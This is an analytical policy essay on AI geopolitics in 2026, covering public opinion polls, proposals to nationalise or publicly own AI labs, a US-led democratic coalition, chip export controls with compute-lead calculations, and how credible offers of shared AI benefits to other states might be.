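*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on an AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 American adults, conducted between 24 and 28 September 2026 with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. In the poll, 64% called the pace of AI development "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly under half thought the same about competing with China, the main purpose of Aschenbrenner's project. President Trump has nevertheless resisted a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage.

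In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans hold this view. When asked which party would handle AI better, 23% of respondents chose the Democrats, 21% chose the Republicans, and 39% trusted neither.

Most Americans also want more AI regulation. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's June and July 2026 survey, 68% of 1,320 respondents said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, rather than "too much" or "about the right amount" (*AI W38 Topline*, 2026). The figure was 65% in the centre's earlier survey in February and March (*AI Topline*, 2026). But the Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found in a February survey that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans that the government could regulate AI effectively.

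Opinion on public ownership seems to depend on how the question is asked. In a Verasight survey of 1,690 adults, 69% supported forcing AI companies to transfer half their stock to a public investment fund, according to The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half*. But in July, Opinion Today (2026) listed a CNBC poll under a headline that described voters as wary of government ownership in companies. Voters may associate a fund with dividends and government ownership with control. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* found that 52% of voters worried more about big technology companies and 47% worried more about big government. In 2019, 58% had worried more about government and 35% more about technology companies.

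None of these questions described a secret government project or an alliance that shares chips. The answers give neither plan a clear mandate, but they are somewhat encouraging for people who want a slowdown or a public stake.

### Public ownership from the left

In 2026 several writers and politicians on the American left also called for the state to take over AI companies, for reasons that had little to do with beating China. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. He argued in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that this would give the public a direct role in AI's future, because the government would have voting shares and equal representation on each company's board.

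In practice, the administration in power would probably use those votes. If Sanders's plan had been in force in February, the government would have had seats on Anthropic's board while it was threatening the company. Support for government stakes is not limited to one party. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) mocked Trump's supporters for handing the federal government shares in private companies after years of denouncing socialism.

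Ackerman would go further and pay the owners nothing. He calls the matter a "sovereignty question" that the people must win, and he wants to use the Defense Production Act to do it. In *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, a November 2025 issue of his newsletter Forever Wars, he expected an AI bubble to burst and the companies to ask for a bailout. The government could then declare AI essential to national security and set contract prices "just pennies shy of confiscatory". Companies could end up in government receivership, with the military in operational control of their data centres.

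Ackerman knows that the Supreme Court's 1952 ruling on the steel mills is an obstacle. He hopes judges will defer to claims of national security, as they often did during the War on Terror, and would add justices to the court if they did not. He would also need a way around the constitutional duty to compensate owners.

He wants an active public and sees the proposal as something a movement can organize around. He compares it to a rent freeze in New York, which also had little support two years earlier. But his method depends on military control, a broad emergency law and weaker courts, the features that make a national project dangerous under a bad president. He admits he has no full programme, and does not explain how citizens would direct the industry after the military seized it.

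The security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders offer a more detailed design. In June they had disagreed with Senator Bernie Sanders's plan in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*. Their August proposal would apply only if OpenAI and Anthropic failed in the financial markets. The government would then split each company in two. The part that develops models would become a national laboratory under congressional oversight. The data centres would become utilities with local or regional owners and regulated prices, like public water or electricity companies.

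The laboratories would publish open models, train them only on properly licensed data and accept no advertising. Staff would earn civil-service pay, and those unwilling to accept it could leave. Schneier and Sanders would also limit training according to its cost and benefit to the public. They want useful AI but reject AGI as a "fanciful and anti-social goal".

This design gives people outside government much more to do than Aschenbrenner's does. Researchers could publish and resign, outsiders could examine the models, and competing private labs could survive. But large problems remain. "Fanciful" is a poor description of AGI when models already write most of the code at major AI companies. Schneier and Sanders do not discuss what terrorists or hostile states could do with the open models. Several commenters on Schneier's blog doubted that the current administration would run such laboratories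 for the public good.

Socialists disagree about whether to nationalize AI. In Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Dustin Guastella argued that the public should own AI because it was built from humanity's collective work. A reply in the same magazine, *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026), called AI a weapon for cheapening labour and concentrating power, and argued that nationalizing it would not change that. Local utilities partly answer this objection. A city that owned its data centre could set prices and perhaps refuse a customer, though it would still depend on the national laboratories for its models.

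## How a coalition of democracies would gain and keep a lead

Most of America's allies would rely on American companies for the best AI models. But American companies rely on the allies too, because nobody can make the most advanced chips without suppliers in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. A democratic coalition would use this mutual dependence to stay ahead of China.

### Amodei's coalition from 2024 to 2026

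In October 2024 Amodei wanted the coalition to achieve "robust military superiority". He thought its lead might be temporary but hoped democracies could make it last. They would also use their lead inside autocracies, to counter propaganda and provide information and AI services that dictators could not block. He imagined every dissident having an AI adviser more skilled than Srđa Popović, an activist who helped topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. He saw no strong reason to think AI would favour democracy by itself, so he thought democracies would have to fight for that outcome.

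In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argued that democracies could also use their lead to make AI safer. Refusing to sell China chips and chipmaking tools would slow its progress for a few years. Democracies could use that time to build powerful AI more carefully and still finish comfortably ahead, while laws and industry standards restrained the race among their own companies. He did not think a general halt could work, because authoritarian countries would continue and nobody could make them stop.

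He also wrote much more about what could go wrong inside the coalition. He ranked the actors he feared might use AI to seize power, with the Chinese Communist Party first and democracies with advanced AI second, ahead of undemocratic countries with large data centres and AI companies like his own. He compared democracies to an immune system, which the body needs but which can turn on it. He argued that they should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic enemies, and he ruled out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely.

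By June the coalition had six operating goals, and Amodei described it as a group of states with standards for entry:

- Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and deny them to adversaries. Two bills then before Congress, known as MATCH and OVERWATCH, would be a good first step.
- They would adopt compatible rules on AI's risks, so that a company could satisfy several regulators at once, and their police and intelligence agencies would work together against terrorists who used AI.
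- They would spread AI's economic benefits, for example by harmonizing the approval of new drugs.
- They would defend each other, and make sure that they had enough drones, cyberdefences and classified computing power to do it.
- They would reject AI-powered repression and adopt civil-liberties safeguards.
- They would coordinate economic support if AI destroyed jobs, because an employment crisis can spread across borders.

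These goals replace "military superiority" with "mutual defence". The change is partly one of tone, since Amodei still wants democracies to be able to contain the regimes that stay outside the coalition. The larger change is that members must now accept limits on their own use of AI. All three essays include the plan to deny China chips, and the rest of the strategy depends on it.

### Pooling the development work

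The members of Amodei's coalition would share supplies and rules, but he does not propose a joint lab. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner wants the allies to build superintelligence together, with the Quebec Agreement as his model. He would bring in Britain for the London-based AI lab Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea for their part in the chip supply chain, and other NATO members and core allies for their wider industry. The trillion-dollar data centres would all be in the United States.

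*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes more fully how such a project might work. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, models it on the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with several allies and a private contractor, Lockheed Martin. Allies that paid more got more of the technology and earlier access. Belfield admits that the programme became notorious for delays and rising costs.

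The allied AI project would start by ordering the next generation of chips in advance, because companies would already have bought the current one. It would use them to train a single model as a trial. If that went well, the partners would pay for a bigger cluster, and decide again before each later one. The project would absorb the remaining private and national efforts only after that, perhaps by becoming the preferred or even the only buyer of the best chips. Arms-control agreements with adversaries would come last.

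Belfield compares the allied project with a private and a purely national one on seven properties. He ranks the allied project first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, resistance to misuse and avoiding a harmful race. He considers a national project more secure. The allied project ranks last on feasibility, and a private one ranks first because several already exist. These rankings are his own judgement, and he says specialists have reached no consensus.

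Belfield expects the American government to make the decisions after consulting the others. The allies' power would come from being able to complain or leave, and he thinks this would make it hard for one leader to plan a surprise attack in secret. But the clusters would be on American soil, with American security, so an ally that left after training had finished would lose access to the model unless it already had a copy. Belfield suggests that licensed bodies in each country might hold the weights. Smaller members should probably insist on that before they pay for anything.

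### How chips become a lead

Governments can control the chip supply because so few companies are involved. Belfield counts only one to three companies at many steps of the supply chain, whereas each item on the nuclear exporters' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Since 2022 the United States has worked with other countries, particularly the Netherlands and Japan, to keep chipmaking equipment from China, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*. Without the most advanced Dutch machines, Chinese factories struggle to make the smallest circuits in quantity. They are also short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need beside the processor.

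A country with weaker chips can compensate, up to a point, by using more of them. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimates that China might need 300,000 of its leading chip, Huawei's Ascend 910C, to match 100,000 Nvidia B200s. China would have to supply more electricity and divide the work among three times as many chips, without the mature software and networking that Nvidia sells.

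A lab with more computing power can build better models because it can do larger training runs and more experiments. Anthropic argues that the experiments matter more than they seem to, because better methods might make up for a shortage of chips, but labs need chips to run the experiments that find those methods. If AI does more of the research, a lab with more chips can also run more AI researchers.

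The chips that train a model also run it, and RAND thinks America's main advantage lies in running models. Even if China had equally good models, the United States could run about ten times as many AI workers. In his June essay, Amodei illustrates what that might mean for a war. He pictures 100 million AI geniuses, with 10 million each assigned to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and intelligence. A rival with the same model and a tenth of the chips would have 10 million in total.

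In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to explain why a lead in AI might decide a conflict. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. But the coalition's technology was 20 or 30 years ahead. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while between 20,000 and 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years would be just as decisive. The comparison depends on that speed and on factories building the new weapons before the other side catches up. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could overcome those as well, by finding submarines and sending tiny drones to sabotage missiles.

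Aschenbrenner and Amodei disagree about what would hold China back. Amodei calls chips and chipmaking tools the greatest single bottleneck. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought China could probably make enough adequate chips within a few years, and that electricity would be the tighter limit. A trillion-dollar cluster would need about 100 gigawatts, but China had added roughly as much generating capacity in the previous decade as the whole United States possessed. He expected America to stay ahead through better algorithms, as long as China did not steal them. Later estimates of Chinese chip production support Amodei's view.

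### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

In a May 2026 paper, Anthropic describes the future it wants and thinks American policy could achieve. In that future, the US government has closed the gaps in its export controls and made it much harder for Chinese labs to copy American models, which are 12 to 24 months ahead. When American labs release something as consequential as Claude Mythos Preview in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Most of the world uses American AI, and Chinese companies compete for few customers outside a narrow group of autocracies. The lead also attracts partners, who enlarge the market and reinforce American success.

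In the other future, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up for the gap by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces. Because Chinese labs can buy, smuggle or rent American chips, Huawei can export its own older chips, and cheap Chinese data centres spread through poorer countries.

Anthropic sells models that compete with Chinese ones, so it would profit from the first future. Anthropic also leaves out the possibility that the United States might tighten its controls and still lose the lead, or keep the lead but lose its allies.

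The 12-to-24-month lead is a goal for 2028. In May 2026, Anthropic estimated that the existing lead was "at least several months" and called such estimates uncertain. Schneier and Sanders, who do not share Anthropic's commercial interest, thought the best free models were only a few months behind. Brookings' *Competing AI Strategies for the US and China* found that American models had a clear lead across many benchmarks, but did not express it in months.

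### Where the numbers on computing power come from

Two figures support Anthropic's hopes for a longer lead. The first is that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector, but only if Washington further restricts China's access to American computing power. Anthropic attributes this figure to "one study", which it does not name in the text.

The second is that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. This figure comes from Chris McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025. McGuire assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate, then 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Even so, the computing power Huawei produced would fall from about 5% of Nvidia's to 4% and then 2%, because Nvidia's chips were improving so fast.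 Anthropic states the 4% as a forecast, but McGuire deliberately chose assumptions that favoured Huawei.

Epoch AI reached a similar result by looking at memory instead. It estimated that Huawei would produce less than 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled memory. With only Chinese-made memory, the figure could stay near 1% until 2028. Memory should become easier to get later in the decade, but Epoch AI still expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three or four years through 2030. In his June 2026 testimony, *AI American Dream*, Feith pointed out that Huawei's newest chip was still behind Nvidia's H100, released in 2022.

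A spokesperson for Nvidia, which wants to sell to China, told The Wire China that leading Chinese models already run well on Chinese hardware, and that this shows the country can produce competitive AI systems at scale. But a model can run well on Huawei's chips while China has far too few of them.

The ratio of Nvidia's output to Huawei's differs from the ratio of American to Chinese computing power, because China has other chipmakers and Chinese labs use many American chips. Estimates of the ratio between the countries vary widely, mostly because analysts count different things. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that the United States had 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China had 4.6 million. That is about three to one, and the ratio of computing power is higher because the American chips are better. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimated that China had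 about 15% of the world's computing power and countries other than the United States and China had another 10%. That leaves about 75% for the United States, or five times China's share, and the group expected this ratio to last through 2027.

The highest figure comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which calculated an American advantage of 21 to 49 times. This covers only computing power produced in 2026 and assumes that no American AI chips reach China by sale or smuggling. The range depends on which number format the newest chips use, since they run faster when they round more coarsely. CSIS warned against "legibility theater", in which analysts measure what is easy to count and neglect what matters. The coalition wants a lead in capability, which is harder to measure than the number of chips.

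### A worked illustration

A simple formula shows how a ratio of computing power might translate into time. Suppose both countries increase their computing power by the same factor every year. The follower reaches the leader's present level after

lead in years = ln(compute ratio) / ln(yearly growth factor)

With a ratio of 11 and 4.5-fold growth, the lead is 2.40 / 1.50, or about 1.6 years (19 months). With 2.5-fold growth, it is 31 months. The table applies the same calculation to the other estimates. The calculation is an illustration, and Anthropic does not say that it used this method.

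| Leader's computing power compared with the follower's | Lead at 4.5-fold yearly growth | Lead at 2.5-fold yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 months | 14 months |
| 5 times | 13 months | 21 months |
| 11 times | 19 months | 31 months |
| 21 times | 24 months | 40 months |
| 49 times | 31 months | 51 months |

Faster growth in computing power shortens the lead in months, but more happens in each month. The formula also shows why a huge advantage in chips adds little time to the lead. If computing power grows 4.5-fold annually, increasing the advantage from 11 times to 49 times lengthens the lead by only a year.

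If the United States has five times China's computing power, the formula gives a lead of 13 to 21 months, much longer than the several months by which Chinese models seem to trail. Part of the explanation may be that labs also improve their models through better algorithms, which Aschenbrenner estimates account for at least half of AI progress. If they account for exactly half, and Chinese labs get every improvement as soon as American labs do, the growth factor in the formula has to be squared, which halves the lead. A fivefold advantage at 4.5-fold growth would then give a lead of about six months, close to the observed gap. An 11-fold advantage would give about ten months, less than Anthropic hopes for.

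This makes protecting ideas about as important as withholding chips. The calculation is crude, though, because it assumes one lab could use all of a country's chips and ignores the share that companies use to serve customers.

### What shortens the lead

Chinese labs can learn from American models without stealing them by using distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic says that Chinese labs have opened thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect these answers. It also says that a former researcher at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, described distillation as a shortcut that saved labs from building their own supply of data. Distillation still requires chips, so stricter chip controls would hinder it too. Anthropic wants Congress to make clear that the practice is illegal.

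Open weights shorten the lead more directly, because anyone can download the model and study its design. Aschenbrenner noted in 2024 that the Chinese model Yi-34B had essentially the same architecture as Llama 2, which Meta had published. A rival that stole a secret model would eliminate the lead at once.

American chips also reach Chinese labs despite the controls. Prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Chinese companies can also avoid smuggling by renting chips abroad. According to the Financial Times, which Anthropic cites, Alibaba and ByteDance trained their main models in South-East Asian data centres on chips that nobody could legally have sold them in China. This was possible because American law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use.

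A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts Chinese firms' remote access to advanced chips. Companies need a licence for such chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese firms, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that the Chinese lab Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost this access completely. If they are right, remote access has been shortening the lead considerably.

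The American government has also weakened its own controls. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales to China of the H200, an older but still powerful Nvidia chip. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* calculated that 280,000 H200s would give the Chinese lab DeepSeek as much computing power as Colossus 2, the giant data centre of Elon Musk's xAI, had in March 2026. With 100,000, DeepSeek could in theory serve more than 800 million users a month.

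These sales might have slowed the growth of China's own chip industry, which is the usual argument for allowing them. *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reported that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero, while Huawei expected its revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion to about $12 billion. The Institute for Progress doubts that exports would hold Huawei back, because Beijing would probably keep demand for domestic chips high through purchasing rules. American chips would then add to China's supply instead of replacing Huawei's. Anthropic also points out that China was spending heavily on its chip industry years before the controls began.

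Higher spending might preserve some of the lead even where controls fail. Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $650 billion in 2026 alone, according to Brookings, and have since raised their plans. AI Futures Project estimates that the controls also raise the cost of computing power for Chinese companies by about 60%.

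Amodei and Aschenbrenner both want the coalition to be able to slow down for safety, but doing so would shorten its lead. Aschenbrenner mentions a delay of six months at a critical stage. A coalition two years ahead would still be ahead after that delay, but one with the lead that Anthropic described in May might use up all of it. It would then have to choose between being careful and staying ahead, which the strategy is supposed to prevent.

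In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark rejects the strategy for a related reason. He argues that the race is against America's own security interests, whatever one thinks of China. He believes developers are much closer to building AGI than to controlling it, so the winner might be the first to lose control. Amodei's answer is the buffer, which is reasonable if the buffer is long and somebody has the authority to use it, but so far it is not long and nobody has that authority.

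### Eighteen days in June

On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration barred all foreign nationals, including citizens of allied countries, from two of Anthropic's models. It lifted the order on 30 June. American Action Forum took the restriction as a sign that export controls, which began with chips and spread to chipmaking equipment and cloud computing, were starting to cover AI models.

A coalition also needs to control access to its best models, because guarding chips achieves little if an adversary can use the models trained on them. Amodei's coalition would limit access to its members, but for 18 days the US government limited it to Americans, shutting out Japanese companies as well as Chinese ones. An agreement among allies could have set out in advance whose citizens would keep access and what notice their governments would get.

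The quick reversal limited the damage, but allies may still remember the order when they decide which models to rely on. Lawfare makes this point about military alliances, where one member's threat changes how the others behave even if that member never carries it out. During the crisis over Greenland, Denmark reportedly stored blood supplies there and planned to blow up runways in case the United States attacked. European governments have since begun to reconsider what they buy from America, how much they depend on its trade, and how they share intelligence with it.

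In Anthropic's preferred future, the world willingly builds on American AI. Four weeks after the company published that scenario, the US government cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models. A government that wants AI nobody else can switch off will look for models it can run on its own machines, and many of the best free ones are Chinese.

Some parts of a coalition exist. The closest to Amodei's supply-chain goal is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the chips, minerals and energy that AI needs. Japan, South Korea, Britain and Australia signed its declaration, and so did Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which are not democracies but have money, energy and large plans for data centres. Pax Silica is therefore an alliance of useful suppliers and investors, whose members don't have to pass any test of how they govern or use AI.

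On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The American government did not sign. According to The Next Web, the signatories agreed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits. Amodei wants one coalition to control chips and coordinate safety rules, but at the end of 2026 different groups of countries were working on each.

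### If the leading member stops acting like a democracy

A coalition led by the United States would give enormous power to whoever governs that country. If an American president ignored the courts, used AI against opponents or threatened an ally's territory, the other members would have helped strengthen the kind of government they had formed the coalition to oppose.

Amodei takes this danger seriously, and wrote in January that the safeguards against turning armies and intelligence agencies on a country's own people were already eroding in some democracies. His main response is his set of membership conditions. Founders as well as later members would have to meet them, and whether a government met them would depend on what it did with AI, whether or not it held elections. The conditions might also help opponents of repression inside a member state, who could argue that a new surveillance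 programme put the country's place in the coalition at risk.

History suggests that alliances do not enforce such conditions against members they need. NATO's 1949 treaty commits its members to democracy and individual liberty, yet Portugal was a founding member despite being a dictatorship, and Greece remained a member while army officers ruled it from 1967 to 1974. Both were strategically valuable. The United States would be far harder to replace in an AI coalition, since it has most of the computing power and nearly all the leading labs.

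The allies would need leverage over Washington, and Belfield thinks the supply chain could provide it. The Dutch, Japanese, South Koreans and Taiwanese could refuse to supply a purely American project and start their own, with British and Canadian researchers and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. In 2024 the European Commission was reportedly considering proposals for €100 billion of AI research over five to seven years, which could have begun such a project. But Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on American protection against China. Belfield doubts they could defend themselves without it, or that Britain and France would extend their nuclear deterrents to Asia, so he considers a coalition without the United States very much a second choice.

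## The offer of benefits to states outside the coalition

The plans offer countries outside the coalition a share of AI's benefits if they follow its safety rules, keep advanced chips away from its rivals and do not build superintelligence themselves. The coalition wants this cooperation even though most countries have nothing it needs as badly as its allies' chip industries.

### Three versions of the offer

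Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness proposes sharing the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with a broad group of countries, including non-democracies, and promising not to use superintelligence offensively against them. In return, these countries would give up their own superintelligence projects, make safety commitments about the AI they deploy, and accept limits on uses that could be both civilian and military. Aschenbrenner does not specify the benefits. The United States would lead, and he mentions no role for the recipients in writing the rules.

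In *IIId. The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner proposes a separate deal for China and other adversaries. The United States would make this offer only once it was clearly going to win. It would guarantee not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, they would accept non-proliferation and safety rules. Aschenbrenner thinks they would have no other option by then, and that a deal would be safer than a standoff in which they might attack Western data centres as a last resort.

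Cullen O'Keefe, who used to work at OpenAI, gives the recipients more influence. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, proposes an agreement with three commitments that apply to rich and poor members alike:

- Members would regulate frontier AI at home according to common safety standards, limited to risks of global catastrophe.
- They would share the benefits of safe AI, and the countries that gained most from AI would have to contribute.
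- They would stop non-members from building or acquiring high-risk systems, mainly through export controls on chips and cloud computing.

Recipients could choose from subsidized access to models, help adapting them to local needs, computing power reserved for running them, training and cash. O'Keefe wants these countries "in the driver's seat" when members decide what to share, and wants them involved in designing the whole agreement from the start. An international organization would publish the standards, and each country would write them into its own law. Inspectors and other members would check compliance. A country that broke the rules could lose its membership, and with it access to frontier chips and software. He leaves open whether only democracies could join, and thinks the agreement would be much weaker if China stayed out and managed to build its own chip industry.

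Amodei would offer outside states membership of the coalition itself, with its shared chips and mutual defence. He wants to make joining as attractive as possible and the disadvantages of staying out clear. Countries less naturally aligned with the democracies could join if they met the coalition's standards, but he does not say who would judge whether they had. Aschenbrenner would accept a dictatorship that gave up its AI project, whereas Amodei would exclude one that used AI to repress its people.

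Two related proposals also put conditions on access. Belfield suggests an agency that would spread AI's benefits and monitor safety, and an agreement under which only countries that met its standards could import the most advanced chips. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes an international body that would develop or buy AI systems and distribute them. Countries could earn access by regulating AI more strictly or limiting its military use.

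### When a state would accept

A simple inequality shows what a government would have to weigh. It is an illustration with invented numbers. A state accepts the offer if

q × b ≥ p × V − r

where b is the benefit on offer, q is the chance that the coalition keeps its promise, p is the chance that the state's own project succeeds, V is the value of success, and r is the cost of trying.

Suppose V = 100, r = 5 and b = 20. A weak state with a 10% chance of success can expect its own project to be worth 0.1 × 100 − 5 = 5. It accepts the offer if q × 20 is at least 5, so q must be at least 0.25. A strong state with a 40% chance of success can expect its project to be worth 0.4 × 100 − 5 = 35. The offer is worth at most 20, so the strong state refuses it even if the promise is certain to be kept.

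The offer therefore appeals most to countries that were unlikely to succeed, and the coalition gains least from their restraint. With these numbers, a country with less than a 5% chance of succeeding would lose by trying, so it should accept almost any offer. It also has very little to bargain with, unless the coalition needs it for something else, such as stopping chip smugglers.

The coalition could win over the strong state by raising the benefit to 35, or to 70 if the state thought the promise had an even chance of being kept. It could also reduce the chance that the state's own project succeeds. If export controls cut that chance from 40% to 20%, the state would accept the original offer once q reached 0.75. The coalition would probably give up less this way than by raising the benefit, but the offer would look more like coercion. Dennis, Manning and colleagues warn in *Options and Motivations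 for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025) that a leading state could restrict technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then present easing the restrictions as a benefit.

The inequality also assigns a broken promise a value of zero, but a broken promise could do harm. As Dennis and colleagues point out, a country that has planned around shared AI may be more vulnerable after losing it than if it had never had it. If a broken promise gives the weak state a payoff of −10, then q × 20 − (1 − q) × 10 must reach 5, and the required chance that the promise is kept doubles to 0.5.

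The type of benefit matters too. In some models of AI competition, sharing technology can intensify a race because a lagging state that receives it has a better chance of winning. In the inequality, sharing technology raises p as well as b. A government that thinks its own superintelligence might escape its control would assign V a lower value and should accept a smaller offer.

### A promise the winner no longer needs to keep

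The coalition has a reason to provide benefits as long as it needs other countries to refrain from pursuing their own AI projects. If it gained a decisive advantage, no country could threaten it by restarting a project, and it could withdraw the benefits without much risk. A government deciding whether to give up its project has to anticipate this.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines the closely related problem of how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use such an advantage to threaten their survival. It identifies two difficulties. The "power shift problem" is that a penalty large enough to deter the United States today may be trivial once AI has transformed its economy and armed forces. The "type shift problem" is that intentions change, since officials who sincerely promise restraint may leave office, or may want something different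 once they could dominate everyone else.

Both difficulties grow with the size of the lead. A coalition one or two years ahead would still need suppliers, customers and allies, and could lose them if it cheated. This makes Amodei's offer more believable than Aschenbrenner's, at least until the lead becomes decisive. When the United States launched Atoms for Peace, it was competing with a nuclear-armed rival for other countries' support. Aschenbrenner would make his offer to China after China had lost most of its power to punish a broken promise.

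Rich countries also have a poor record of keeping smaller promises. The United Nations has long asked them to spend 0.7% of national income on foreign aid. According to Dennis and colleagues, only five of 31 members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, spent more than that in 2023.

American policy on AI exports has been particularly unstable. In its last days, the Biden administration published a rule that sorted countries into three groups for buying advanced chips, with almost no restrictions on a small set of close allies. By early May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the Trump administration had signalled that it would repeal the rule, which had not yet taken effect. The June 2026 order that cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models affected even close allies. This record gives other governments a reason to assume a low q, though it does not prove that a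 formal treaty would fail.

### Ways to make the promise believable

One remedy is to sign the agreement before anyone knows who will win. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that the United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it reached superintelligence first. Both should prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything. Once one side has won, it has no incentive to agree. This might work between countries that both have a real chance of winning, but nobody expects Kenya or Peru to win, so they could not offer a share of the benefits in return. Signing early also does not stop the winner from breaking the agreement later.

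Another remedy is for a president to promise publicly to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that breaking the promise would damage America's reputation. Patell and Guest doubt that this would be enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States gained from it. Other countries normally punish a state that breaks its promises by refusing to deal with it again, but a state with a decisive advantage might not need them. An aggressive government could also pretend to be restrained until it had that advantage.

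Patell and Guest therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten its adversaries' survival. They discuss practical measures such as writing respect for sovereignty into the rules that models follow, and using hardware to prevent AI systems from having certain capabilities. Outsiders would need to be able to check these measures, as they would with models trained to refuse unlawful orders.

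They are more hopeful if adversaries are unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible or whether the United States will get one. An adversary might also expect to catch up eventually, so the promise would only have to last until then. Under those conditions, restraint could reduce the risk of war even if nobody fully trusted it.

A promise to share benefits is harder to keep than a promise not to attack, because the coalition has to keep providing the benefits. It could solve part of this problem by providing them in advance. Dennis and colleagues distinguish between sharing the resources used to develop AI, access to finished systems, and the money that AI earns. Chips, downloaded models and cash are much harder to take back than online access to a model, which a company can switch off at any time.

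But benefits that are hard to take back are riskier for the coalition. O'Keefe warns that a country could leave the agreement and keep the chips and model weights it had received, which would defeat the purpose of non-proliferation. He thinks the agreement may depend on finding benefits that help recipients without creating this risk, but he does not claim to have found them.

Investments in electricity grids, internet connections and training for ordinary users would be useful whatever happened to the agreement. About a third of the world's population lacks reliable internet access. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting immediately with digital infrastructure and AI applications for development. This could help a poor country a lot, but it would probably not persuade a country with a serious AI project to abandon it.

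A more ambitious idea is an international fund that would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends. Its income would rise with the companies' profits, so recipients would not depend on yearly aid budgets. However, the countries where the companies were based could still tax the dividends or seize the shares.

### Who writes the rules

Aschenbrenner and Amodei mostly ask what the coalition should give other countries. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Ryan (2026) argues that those countries should help write the rules. Writing for the Toda Peace Institute a few days after Amodei's June essay, he welcomes its call for binding regulation but criticizes its international proposals. Amodei mentions developing countries only once in the essay, as recipients of benefits. Yet many are among the countries most exposed to AI's dangers, because their hospitals have little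 spare capacity, their infrastructure has weak cyberdefences, and their economies rely on a few digital platforms.

Ryan thinks a closed coalition would struggle to verify what others were doing. Inspectors need access to the places where the risks are, which may be in countries the members do not trust. An engineered pathogen or an AI system that escaped human control would not stop at the coalition's borders. He also thinks a coalition would lack legitimacy, because people are more likely to follow rules they helped to shape. This is a particular problem for democracies, which weaken their claim to authority when they shut others out of decisions.

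He wants the UN General Assembly to start work on verification before the next big advance in AI. The most exposed countries would have a central role in setting standards for testing and reporting. Arms-control specialists would design inspections that could work between rivals. A body with wider support than any one coalition would then certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

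Such a body might reach agreement too late, or agree on measures too weak to help. Aschenbrenner calls an international safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that if a lead of a few months could be decisive, any country would be tempted to break the treaty in secret and would fear that others were already doing so. He also points to the disappointing record of treaties on climate change, which he considers a much easier problem. O'Keefe is less dismissive but also thinks that an international regulator with direct power over national AI industries is out of reach for now.

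Ryan raises a similar objection himself. In 2001, the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, ending a decade of negotiations. He concludes that work on verification should start early. The episode supports his critics more than he allows, because one powerful country stopped the process, and either the United States or China could block his proposed authority in the same way.

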